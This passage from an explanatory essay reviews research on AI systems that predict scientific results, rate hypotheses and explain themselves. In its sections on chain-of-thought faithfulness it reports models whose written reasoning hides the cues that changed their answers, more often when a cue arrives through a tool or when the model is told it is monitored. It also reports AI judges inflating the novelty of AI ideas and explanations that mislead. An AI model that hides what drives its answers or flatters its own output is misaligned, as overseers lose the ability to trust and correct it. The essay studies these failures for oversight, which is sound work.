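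In the table, 100% is the average shortfall from choosing at random, and 0% would mean always including the best experiment. The middle column shows results for a simple statistical method that predicts each result from the most similar past experiments.

| Kind of experiment | Claude without records | Statistical method with records | Claude with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model | 21% | 14% | 5% |
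| Training a diffusion language model | 29% | 16% | 4% |
| Teaching a model mathematics | 55% | 47% | 33% |
| Teaching a model to code | 53% | 51% | 20% |
| Making a model run faster | 84% | 38% | 59% |

Claude chose better than chance even without records, and much better with them. Just 34 earlier results were enough to cut its shortfall on the coding experiments by more than half. The simple method did best in the last row, so a language model isn't always the best way to use past results.

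Records also mattered more than the choice of model or how long it reasoned. In one setting, Wang and colleagues measured how well the rankings from 13 models matched the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Scores ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records beat the strongest without them. Raising Claude's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved its score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that good intuition comes from practice with feedback. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) cites a related finding by Jansen and colleagues that theories distilled from the literature predict later results better than a model's built-in knowledge does.

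Results from other models can mislead, however. In one experiment, researchers varied a training procedure called Muon in a small language model. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so the statistical method predicted an improvement of 0.018 on the researchers' scale. But this model already used Muon, and the change made it worse by 0.036. Claude, working without records, had predicted a decline of 0.035.

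In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the whole cycle of choosing an experiment, interpreting the result and choosing the next. They gave eight AI research tasks to 20 models and 24 human experts, with at least two experts per task. The models and experts directed the work, and a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. The main measure is the computing time the best expert on a task needed to reach a given score, divided by the time a model needed to reach the same score. For example, if the expert needed 20 hours and the model needed 10, the ratio is 2.

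Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. On these tasks, the best model chose experiments more efficiently than the best of a small group of experts.

Experts may still be better at some parts of the job. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. The models' predictions were also imprecise. On 1,173 experiments from the study, they closed only about half the gap between crudely guessing that the next score would equal the last one and making the best prediction that random variation allows.

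### Why wet-lab science may be harder to predict

The results from AI research look far better than those from the natural sciences, but part of the difference arises because a random guess between two ideas is right half the time, while a random guess at a number is almost never right. The models in Sehwag and colleagues' study also had no special training in predicting results and no records from the laboratory in question. A model that fails to predict exactly how strongly each compound acts might still rank the compounds usefully, but the study did not test this.

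There are also reasons to expect a real difference. An experiment on an AI model usually gives a numerical result within hours or days, and the computer can log every setting. Researchers can keep records of failed runs as well as successful ones, and repeat a run with only the random starting point changed. Living cells, by contrast, differ from batch to batch, and a published paper may leave out a detail that affects the result.

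Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick and reliable scoring. When they hid the scoring method in four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure the drop is real. Many questions in biology are more like the tasks with hidden scoring, since a researcher may have to decide what counts as success before measuring it.

The tasks also did not call for very original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions from the AI systems, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either. The models' good scores are therefore more evidence of skill at choosing and combining known methods than of skill at judging a hypothesis unlike any before.

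A biology laboratory could still copy what worked for Wang and colleagues by recording every compound it tests, including the failures, and giving the records to the model. Nobody has shown that this would help as much with bacteria as it does with AI models, but the records would be easy to keep.

### How scientists rate AI hypotheses

For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) identified the scientific puzzle behind each of 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses to explain it. Each participating scientist received five hypotheses about the puzzle in their own preprint and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and how willing they would be to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 provided a total of 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

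When judging whether they would pursue a hypothesis, the scientists gave its probability more than twice the weight of either novelty or feasibility. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as less novel but more likely to be true. This could be bias, but they had already done the research, so a hypothesis like theirs may have seemed likely because their data supported it. Their ratings are therefore better informed than most, but a poor measure of whether they could have picked out the true hypotheses beforehand.

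The most cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, even though they rated them as highly for novelty, feasibility and probability as other scientists did. Everyone in the study knew that an AI system had written the hypotheses, so the most cited scientists may have been reacting to the source.

The models hardly ever proposed that an expected effect would be absent. Human authors did so in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 91% of the few papers that predicted no effect, none of the models suggested that hypothesis. If many scientists came to suspect that the food preservative causes dementia, the hypothesis that it doesn't would be well worth testing, but a language model probably wouldn't propose it.

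### AI judges that overrate AI ideas

Bao and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a research system built on OpenAI's o4-mini to rate the hypotheses. None of their ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The scientists gave weak ideas low marks, but the AI systems put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging them to use extreme scores made little difference.

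The AI judges also rated the AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. Gemini gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 out of 9 and the authors' 4.36. The scientists had not rated their own hypotheses, so the study could not directly compare their preferences with those of the AI judges.

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, made such a comparison in computer science. They took the research question behind a published paper and set it against the best of five questions that GPT-5.5 had written from the same background reading. Two experts, who did not know which was which, decided which question was less obvious. Two AI judges did the same. For 50 papers, the results were:

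| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Second expert | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions were presented as gaps in the literature but were small changes to one of the background papers. There were only two experts, and they agreed on only 60% of the pairs. They may have recognised some of the human questions, which came from well-cited papers. Even so, the AI judges differed from them so sharply that an overseer should not let a model decide alone whether an AI idea is more original than a human one.

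A model's comments on an idea can be much better than its score. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, had six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, assess the novelty of ideas in machine learning. The models made between 61% and 80% of the points experts made about the same ideas. But they rarely gave the right score to ideas the experts placed at the top or bottom of the scale, because they favoured the middle. An overseer therefore can't trust a model's score just because its comments are sensible.

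Training can improve the scores. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on their scientists' ratings. Given two hypotheses, the trained model correctly predicted which one a biologist had rated more novel in 69% of cases, and which one more probable in 67%. They point out that peer reviewers of conference papers agree only 61% of the time about which of two papers is better. That is a different task, so the comparison doesn't show that the model judges hypotheses better than a scientist would. Unlike Wen and colleagues' system, which learned which ideas had worked, this model learned what scientists think of hypotheses.

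### What agreement with experts is worth

*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much closer agreement between experts and a newer AI judge. Three experts rated 72 ideas for AI research on six qualities. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another, and GPT-6 Astra's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs. The model matched the experts' agreement with one another on every quality except soundness, which is whether the argument for an idea holds together. A weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B, had a correlation of only 0.43 with the experts. The low figures in Bao and colleagues' study may therefore be partly due to its use of older models as judges, although the fields and raters also differed.

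This does not conflict with the finding that AI judges overrate AI questions. GPT-6 Astra generated all 72 ideas itself, so the test contained no human ideas for it to underrate. If a judge scored every idea exactly two points higher than the experts did, its scores would still correlate perfectly with theirs.

Nor does the agreement show that the judge can pick ideas that work. Suppose that the judge's ratings have a correlation *a* with the experts' ratings, and that the experts' ratings have a correlation *b* with success. The judge's own correlation with success, *c*, can then be anywhere in this range:

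*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) ≤ *c* ≤ *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

If *a* is 0.59 and *b* is 0.3, *c* can be anything from −0.59 to 0.95, so the judge might be far better than the experts at spotting success or might do worse than chance. If *b* were 0.9, *c* would have to be at least 0.18. Agreement with experts is therefore good evidence only where the experts are good at predicting results. In Sehwag and colleagues' study, experts were good at predicting the small group of results that they considered predictable. In Wen and colleagues' study, the experts' majority view did no better than chance, so a model that matched it perfectly would have been useless for choosing ideas.

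### Ratings before and after the work

Two studies by the computer scientist Chenglei Si and colleagues compared ratings of research ideas before and after people tried them. The first involved more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Reviewers who did not know the source of the ideas rated the AI ideas above the human ones. In the second study, researchers carried out ideas of both kinds. When reviewers rated them again, the AI ideas' scores fell relative to those of the human ideas. Mule and colleagues cite this work as evidence that an idea can be novel and well argued but still fail in practice.

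The second set of ratings was still opinion, but the reviewers now had experimental results to consider. Part of a high rating is usually luck, as with the winner of Robin's drug comparison, but luck alone does not explain why ratings fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones.

The way the ideas were written up may be part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues had AI systems expand short descriptions of ideas into detailed proposals without changing the central idea. In one set-up, the average soundness score from two AI judges rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while the scores for importance fell slightly. They conclude that soundness scores depend mainly on how detailed the description is. A language model can add detail to a bad idea as easily as to a good one, and training that rewards approval encourages this. Detail may have influenced the experts' ratings in Si and colleagues'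 first study in the same way, though Liu and colleagues measured the effect only in AI judges.

Wen and colleagues tested their trained system on 35 unpublished ideas from Si's project, some of them AI-generated, that researchers had already carried out. The system picked the better of two ideas 63.6% of the time. The sample is small, but the system could not have memorized the answers because neither the ideas nor their results had ever been public. A laboratory that had tested enough of its own compounds could train a similar system on them. The tested compounds would need to include some that both its chemists and its network had ranked low, because otherwise the laboratory would have no record of the good compounds they had missed.

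## Whether the intuition can be recovered from the model

The systems that best predicted which research ideas would work gave no reasons, and similar systems did worse when they had to give them. An overseer could therefore let a system judge without giving reasons and try to recover them afterwards. The easiest method is to ask the system. Researchers can also examine its internal activity or fit a human-readable model to its predictions.

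### Asking the model

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning reveals what determined an answer, researchers create cases where they already know what determined it. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question about chemistry. The researchers ask again, adding the line "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model now answers A, the added line, or cue, probably changed its answer, and the researchers look for an acknowledgement of this in the reasoning. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) applies a strict standard, under which the reasoning must identify the cue as a reason for the answer, not just mention the professor's opinion.

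Young (2026, *Lie to Me*) gave 12 models with public weights 498 questions and six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the answer, Young found this acknowledged in the reasoning 89.9% of the time for the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and 39.7% for the worst, Seed-1.6-Flash. An earlier study had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rates also depend on how researchers judge the reasoning. Three automated methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

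Young's most useful result for an overseer may come from a cruder method, a keyword search. It found an acknowledgment of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only about 28.6% of the final answers. A scientist who reads only the finished rationale would miss most of the admissions.

AI systems that help with research read papers, emails and laboratory notes, which can contain unintended cues. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 models with cues about a user's preferences, such as the user's politics. Some cues stated the preference, while others, such as emails, required the model to infer it. The researchers put the same cue either in the user's message or in the output of a tool. Among answers that followed the preference, they measured how often the model's reasoning stated a decision to follow it. In all 15 models,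 this happened less often when the model had to infer the preference, and less often when the cue came through a tool. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

These were questions of opinion, but a laboratory could have the same problem. If the chemists' emails show that they favour compound 3, a system that reads the emails might move the compound up the list but write a rationale about cell walls.

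### Omission and unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that written reasoning can leave out a cue without being false, because any short account of a computation spread across a whole network has to omit something. In their cue tests on three small models, at least 80% of the cases counted as unfaithful. But in many settings, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of those cases, so the reasoning had affected the answer even though it never mentioned the cue.

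They also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor cue, one model had about a 90% chance of mentioning the cue at least once in 16 attempts. They take this to suggest that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness. This is little reassurance to someone who reads a single rationale, because a model that mentioned the cue in only 13% of its attempts would also have about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. When cues were hidden in formatting, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

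Zaman and Srivastava are right that omission is not falsehood, but an overseer who wants to know why compound 3 ranks above compound 60 needs what the model left out. A planted hint is an easy case because the model could mention it in one sentence, whereas a learned intuition may consist of thousands of small influences. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that even a planted hint acts as a subtle bias that builds up over the course of the reasoning, mostly without being stated, in which case there would be no single point at which to mention it.

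Researchers can look for such influences without planting any. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a program that lists factors that might affect a model's decisions, varies them in the input, and reports those that change the decisions but seldom appear in the model's reasoning. For example, a laboratory could change the supplier's name on a compound's record and see whether the compound's rank changes.

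Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether stated reasons predict the next answer

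Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judged explanations by their use to someone else. A model read a short description of a patient, said whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then had to predict what the first would say about a similar patient who differed in one or two respects. It made one prediction without seeing the explanation and another after seeing it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

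gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model was right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

The gains ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some access to their own workings that outsiders lack. This supports stated rationales better than the cue tests do, but even the best explanations left nearly two-thirds of the errors uncorrected. The case descriptions also contained only a few facts, far fewer than a chemist would consider when judging a new drug.

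Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every model that used them into a wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving it into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

### What an unfaithful rationale is still good for

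Suppose a language model says that compound 3 will kill the bacterium because it blocks an enzyme that builds the cell wall. Chemists can measure whether the compound blocks the enzyme. If it does, and the bacterium can't live without the enzyme, they have a good reason to expect the compound to work, even if the model ranked it highly for some other reason. The rationale then serves as a second hypothesis, which may be cheaper to test than the original.

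But the chemists still would not know how to interpret the rest of the list. If the enzyme had nothing to do with the ranking, finding that compound 3 blocks the enzyme would not help them judge compound 4. And if compound 3 turned out not to block the enzyme, the hypothesis could still be true, because the compound might kill the bacterium in another way.

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) holds, like Duede, that a discovery may have an opaque origin. But it also argues that peer reviewers cannot adequately evaluate AI-generated justifications, partly because these may not reflect the system's actual reasoning. This matters when someone uses the justification to decide how far to trust the system, but not when the claim is about an enzyme, because a reviewer can check the evidence without knowing how the system reached the claim. Another reason the paper gives,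 that AI systems produce more than people can review, is harder to answer.

### Reading a network's activity

Researchers can also examine the model's internal computation instead of relying on the explanation it gives. When a network processes an input, each of its units, or neurons, produces a number called an activation. Researchers can record every activation, but they then have to work out what the numbers represent.

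One tool is a probe, which tests whether a network represents a property such as a molecule's weight. Researchers fit a simple formula that predicts the weight from the network's activations. If the formula works on new molecules, the activations contain information about weight. But researchers can only probe for properties they think of, and the network may not use the information they find.

A sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody named in advance. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one input, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. If **x** is the original list of activations, **x̂** the rebuilt one and *f*ᵢ the strength of feature *i*, training minimises the average of

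‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ* Σ|*f*ᵢ|

as *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) explains. The squared difference penalises poor rebuilding, the sum penalises using many features at once, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Researchers then examine the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "contains a ring with nitrogen". They can also measure how sharply the network's output responds to each feature, much as the mathematicians studying knots did with their network's inputs.

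### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero that human players lacked (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). They took positions in which AlphaZero chose one line of play over another, and searched for directions in its activations that separated the chosen lines from the rejected ones. They treated each direction as a candidate concept.

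The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that 97.6% of candidate concepts failed a test of whether they could be taught. For each concept, the researchers trained another AI player on positions that exemplified it and checked whether that player learned more than it did from random positions. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because human games already contained the same information, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

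Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%. These percentages fit 12 puzzles per round for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean the group went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. No comparison group tried both sets without studying the solutions, so some of the gain may have come from practice or an easier second set. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and a proof of concept.

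It is still the most encouraging result on recovering an intuition, because the chess players learned from examples without anyone putting the concept into words, much as Polanyi's medical students learned to recognise diseases. But the players were among the best in the world, and a less expert overseer might have learned nothing from the same puzzles.

Human concepts may also be harder to find in the layers closer to a network's decision. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people don't have, or familiar ideas in a form the researchers' method could not detect.

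### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

In science, the recovered intuition also has to be true of the world. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, describes trying to recover one from Pleiades, a model that the company Prima Mente built to analyse DNA.

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente used the model Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from these fragments, with data from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. Earlier research suggested that methylation, the pattern of small chemical tags on the DNA, would be the important signal. Goodfire's probes showed that Pleiades represented both methylation and fragment length. Nine features found with a sparse autoencoder accounted for most of the model's success at detecting the disease, and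 all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

This let the researchers state a hypothesis, that the lengths of DNA fragments in the blood carry a sign of Alzheimer's. To test it, they built a simple classifier without Pleiades. They started with 2,478 candidate features, seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome. They then selected features on each of 100 random resamplings of the training data and kept the 11 that were selected at least 90 times.

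The length classifier scored 0.78 on 25 people from a separate study, on the same measure used for the aftershock network, where guessing would score 0.5. Similar classifiers based on methylation or on the types of cell that had died scored 0.55 and 0.54 respectively, and combining all three kinds of data gave 0.84. The length classifier scored 0.51 on data about Parkinson's disease, so it does not seem to detect brain disease in general.

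These results are uncertain because they come from only 25 people. The 95% confidence interval is 0.56 to 0.95 for the length classifier and 0.29 to 0.79 for the methylation classifier, so the length classifier's lead may be partly luck. Goodfire also warns that fragment length could track something other than the disease. For example, if the clinics had stored patients' blood for longer than healthy volunteers' blood, the fragments might differ for that reason alone. Goodfire says tests in larger groups are under way.

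The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, but Pleiades led them to test fragment length first. Biologists already use fragment length to look for cancer, so someone might have tried it for Alzheimer's without examining the inside of a model. Still, for a laboratory with thousands of possible signals and a small budget, guidance on which to test first is valuable even if the hypothesis turns out to be false.

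### Readable substitutes and what they lose

Goodfire fitted its simple classifier to people's diagnoses. Researchers who want to reproduce a model's judgments, including its mistakes, can instead fit a simple substitute to the model's own predictions. They run many inputs through the model, record the outputs, and look for a short formula or list of features that gives the same outputs on new inputs. The knot theorem began with a formula that used only one quantity and was as accurate as the network, but the readable version is usually less accurate than the model.

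*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much is lost when single neurons in a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, are described in words. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a short description of what it did. Using only the description, a judge model distinguished passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because most random text is unrelated to any given neuron. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the language model worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values that another model had simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, so the description lost about a quarter of what the neuron contributed.

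A judgment also involves many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons a model needs for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many as the smallest. Even if people could read every neuron, a full list of the reasons for one judgment might be too long to use, unless many of the neurons expressed the same idea.

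The readable version of a model may leave out only noise, or it may leave out knowledge that nobody has managed to state briefly. A laboratory can find out by testing cases where the two versions disagree. Suppose chemists have a short formula that matches most of a network's predictions about which compounds work. They test ten compounds that only the network predicts will work and ten that only the formula does. One of the two must be right about each compound. If the network is right about 15 of the 20, which would happen by luck at most about 2% of the time, it probably captures something that the formula misses. If it is right about ten, the chemists have no evidence that they would lose anything by using the formula instead. The formula might even do better, because simplifying a model can remove its mistakes.

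Even if the network has learned something the current formula misses, someone may later find a better formula that states it briefly. The grandmasters' results also suggest that people can sometimes learn from examples what nobody has stated.

### Telling an explanation from a plausible story

A sceptic can object that an ingenious person will find a story to fit almost any output. A current dispute shows how hard it can be to tell whether this has happened. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread such cases, that this neuron detects a V shape cats and cars share, and that people can understand most neurons directly. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to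 the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) gives this view some support. It reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. If the neuron had responded to cats and teapots, someone might have found a feature they share, such as curves.

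We can answer the sceptic by using the explanation to make predictions and testing them. If the neuron detects V shapes, it should respond to a V that is neither a cat nor a car, and stop responding to a cat when someone edits out the V. Tigges and colleagues ran a test of this kind, using the neuron descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. Descriptions that merely fitted past examples would be unlikely to lead to such text.

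A recovered explanation should therefore predict the model's judgments on new cases and help people make better judgments. The grandmasters' puzzles tested both, because the players had to find the moves of a program that plays better than they do. Goodfire tested its classifier against diagnoses, which is evidence about the disease but not about how closely the classifier follows Pleiades. An explanation can also help by exposing a bad intuition, such as a preference for compounds that glow.

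Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, show how demanding the first requirement is. Their AI system looks for odd behaviour in language models and tries to explain it by editing prompts. For example, Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which did not match how it used them. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts, which is good evidence that the names had caused it.

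The researchers then used thousands of such edits to test three tools for interpreting a model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than without them, although in earlier studies all three had helped uncover behaviour that researchers had planted. The tools usually detected both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but seldom the link between them. One tool describes activations in ordinary language, and its descriptions stated that the first caused the second for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

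Finding fragment length inside Pleiades, or a V inside an image model, therefore does not establish that the model's judgments depend on it. To test that, someone has to change the feature and see whether the output changes. Engineers could do this easily for the ranked list by altering one part of compound 3 at a time and recording each new score. If chemists could then predict which of ten unfamiliar compounds the network would rank highest, they would have recovered at least part of its intuition.

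## How an overseer can decide what to test and when to act

Chemists who had learned to predict the network's rankings would still have 100 compounds and only enough money to test 20. They would need a rule for choosing which ones to test, and it would have to work even if nobody understood the intuition behind the rankings.

### When a test is worth its cost

A test of compound 3 can turn out in four ways. The compound works and passes, works and fails, is useless and fails, or is useless and passes. Let *p* be the prior probability that it works, *s* the power of the experiment and *a* its false positive rate. Suppose that a true finding is worth *V* to the laboratory, that a false one wastes *F* in follow-up work, and that the test costs *c* whatever the result. If a compound that fails brings no further gain or loss, the test is worth running when

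*p* · *s* · *V* − (1 − *p*) · *a* · *F* > *c*

Here *p* · *s* · *V* is the expected gain from a compound that works and passes, and (1 − *p*) · *a* · *F* is the expected waste on a useless one that passes anyway. Solving for *p* shows that it must exceed (*c* + *aF*) / (*sV* + *aF*). The laboratory's experiment has *s* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.05. If *V* = 10, *F* = 5 and *c* = 1, then *p* must exceed 1.25/8.25, or about 15%. Changing one number at a time moves this threshold a long way:

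| Change | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| A true finding is worth 100 instead of 10 | 1.6% |
| The test costs 0.1 instead of 1 | 4% |
| The test costs 4 instead of 1 | 52% |
| A false finding wastes 100 instead of 5 | 46% |
| 20% of useless compounds pass instead of 5% | 22% |

Curtis-Trudel and colleagues point out that an AI model can justify pursuing an idea by lowering the cost as well as by raising the expected value. A model could lower the cost by suggesting a cheaper experiment, even if it could not predict which compounds work.

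Peirce worked on the economics of this choice in an 1879 note. *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (Wible, 1994) describes the note as an economic model of how scientists select projects, and suggests that it may have been the first piece of modern scientific research in economics. In a passage reprinted online as *Economy of Research* (2004), Peirce advised beginning with the study that returns the most for the money, continuing until it returns no more than the next-best study would, and then carrying on with both.

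In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), Peirce added that a hypothesis that takes two or three days to test should come before one that takes a month, even if it seems much less likely. The same order follows from the rule above. Before subtracting the cost of the test, a compound with a 20% chance of working has an expected gain of 1.4, and one with a 10% chance has 0.575. If the first takes 30 days to test and the second takes three, the second has about four times the expected gain per day.

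The rule considers one test at a time, but a result can also change the prospects of other compounds. If compound 3 fails, its close chemical relatives become less likely to work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives a formula for planning a whole series of experiments. If *C*(*H*) is the expected cost of settling a set of hypotheses *H*, then

*C*(*H*) = min over experiments *e* of [ *c*(*e*) + Σ Pr(*o* | *e*, *H*) × *C*(*H* after *o*) ]

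where *o* is a possible result. In other words, the best next experiment is the one with the lowest total of its own cost and the expected cost of everything still to do. No efficient method is known for finding the best plan in general, so planners use approximations, such as choosing the experiment that they expect to reduce uncertainty most.

### Finding out how good the list is

The rule requires a value for *p*, and Peirce warned in the same lecture that likelihoods are "mostly merely subjective", except for objective likelihoods with strong evidence behind them. A measured hit rate would qualify, but the network's score would not until somebody had compared such scores with results. In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*, Peirce (1901) also thought that people might as well abandon many questions unless they could guess right before trying very many hypotheses. A laboratory can measure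 whether its network has that ability.

An overseer who tests only the top 20 compounds never learns how often the others work. Lenders have a similar difficulty, known as the selective labels problem. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains. Insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can reach wrong conclusions about what fraud looks like, according to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025).

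The laboratory could instead test the 15 top-ranked compounds and five chosen at random from the other 85. Suppose that 20% of the top-ranked compounds work and 10% of the randomly chosen ones do. By the rule, a randomly chosen compound isn't worth testing for its own sake, since it returns 0.575 for a cost of 1. Testing all five loses about two units per round, but the laboratory learns how much the ranking helps and that each list still contains about eight working compounds it did not test.

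The laboratory learns this slowly. After ten rounds, with a new list each time, 30 of the 150 compounds chosen by rank would work, and five of the 50 chosen at random. The gap between 20% and 10% would be about 1.9 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance), just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. To have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the laboratory would need about 23 rounds. Testing ten compounds of each kind per round would barely help, since the gap after ten rounds would be 2.0 standard errors.

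These figures assume that the laboratory knows which of the tested compounds work, but its experiment misses a fifth of the working ones. Even if follow-up work exposed every false pass, the laboratory would expect to find only 24 working compounds in the first group and four in the second, and the gap after ten rounds would be about 1.6 standard errors. If it counted every pass as a success, the gap would be only 1.3 standard errors. But the laboratory has to choose its next compounds anyway, and the ranking is a better way to choose them than a lottery because it has done twice as well so far.

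The fraud paper proposes a less wasteful lottery, in which a case with twice the score has twice the chance of selection. Its simulations suggest that this method learns correctly over time, though nobody has proved that it always will. A laboratory using this lottery would have to record each compound's chance of selection and adjust for it when comparing results.

### Predictions, blinding and replication

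Before each test, the laboratory should record what will count as a pass, along with the system's and the chemists' separate estimates of how likely a pass is. This record helps an overseer decide whose forecasts to use next time, because in one study the experts' confidence was a good guide to which of their predictions were right, and the models' confidence was not. The record should include the compounds that failed and those that nobody tested.

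Someone should also search the literature before the laboratory pays for a test, because an earlier trial may change *p* or make the test unnecessary. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 systems that automate research, mostly research on AI, and found that only nine reported any method for checking whether an idea was new. That count is approximate, because a second person who classified ten of the systems from their abstracts agreed with the first in only 60% of cases. Twenty systems had released their code, but only nine had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

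Nine of the systems were described as using their own results to decide what to do next. An outside measurement guided that decision in only one of them, a materials-research system that predates agents built on language models. Seven relied on signals such as a benchmark score or an automated reviewer, and the remaining one was presented without evidence that its loop worked as claimed. An overseer should not count a system's self-assessed successes in its hit rate.

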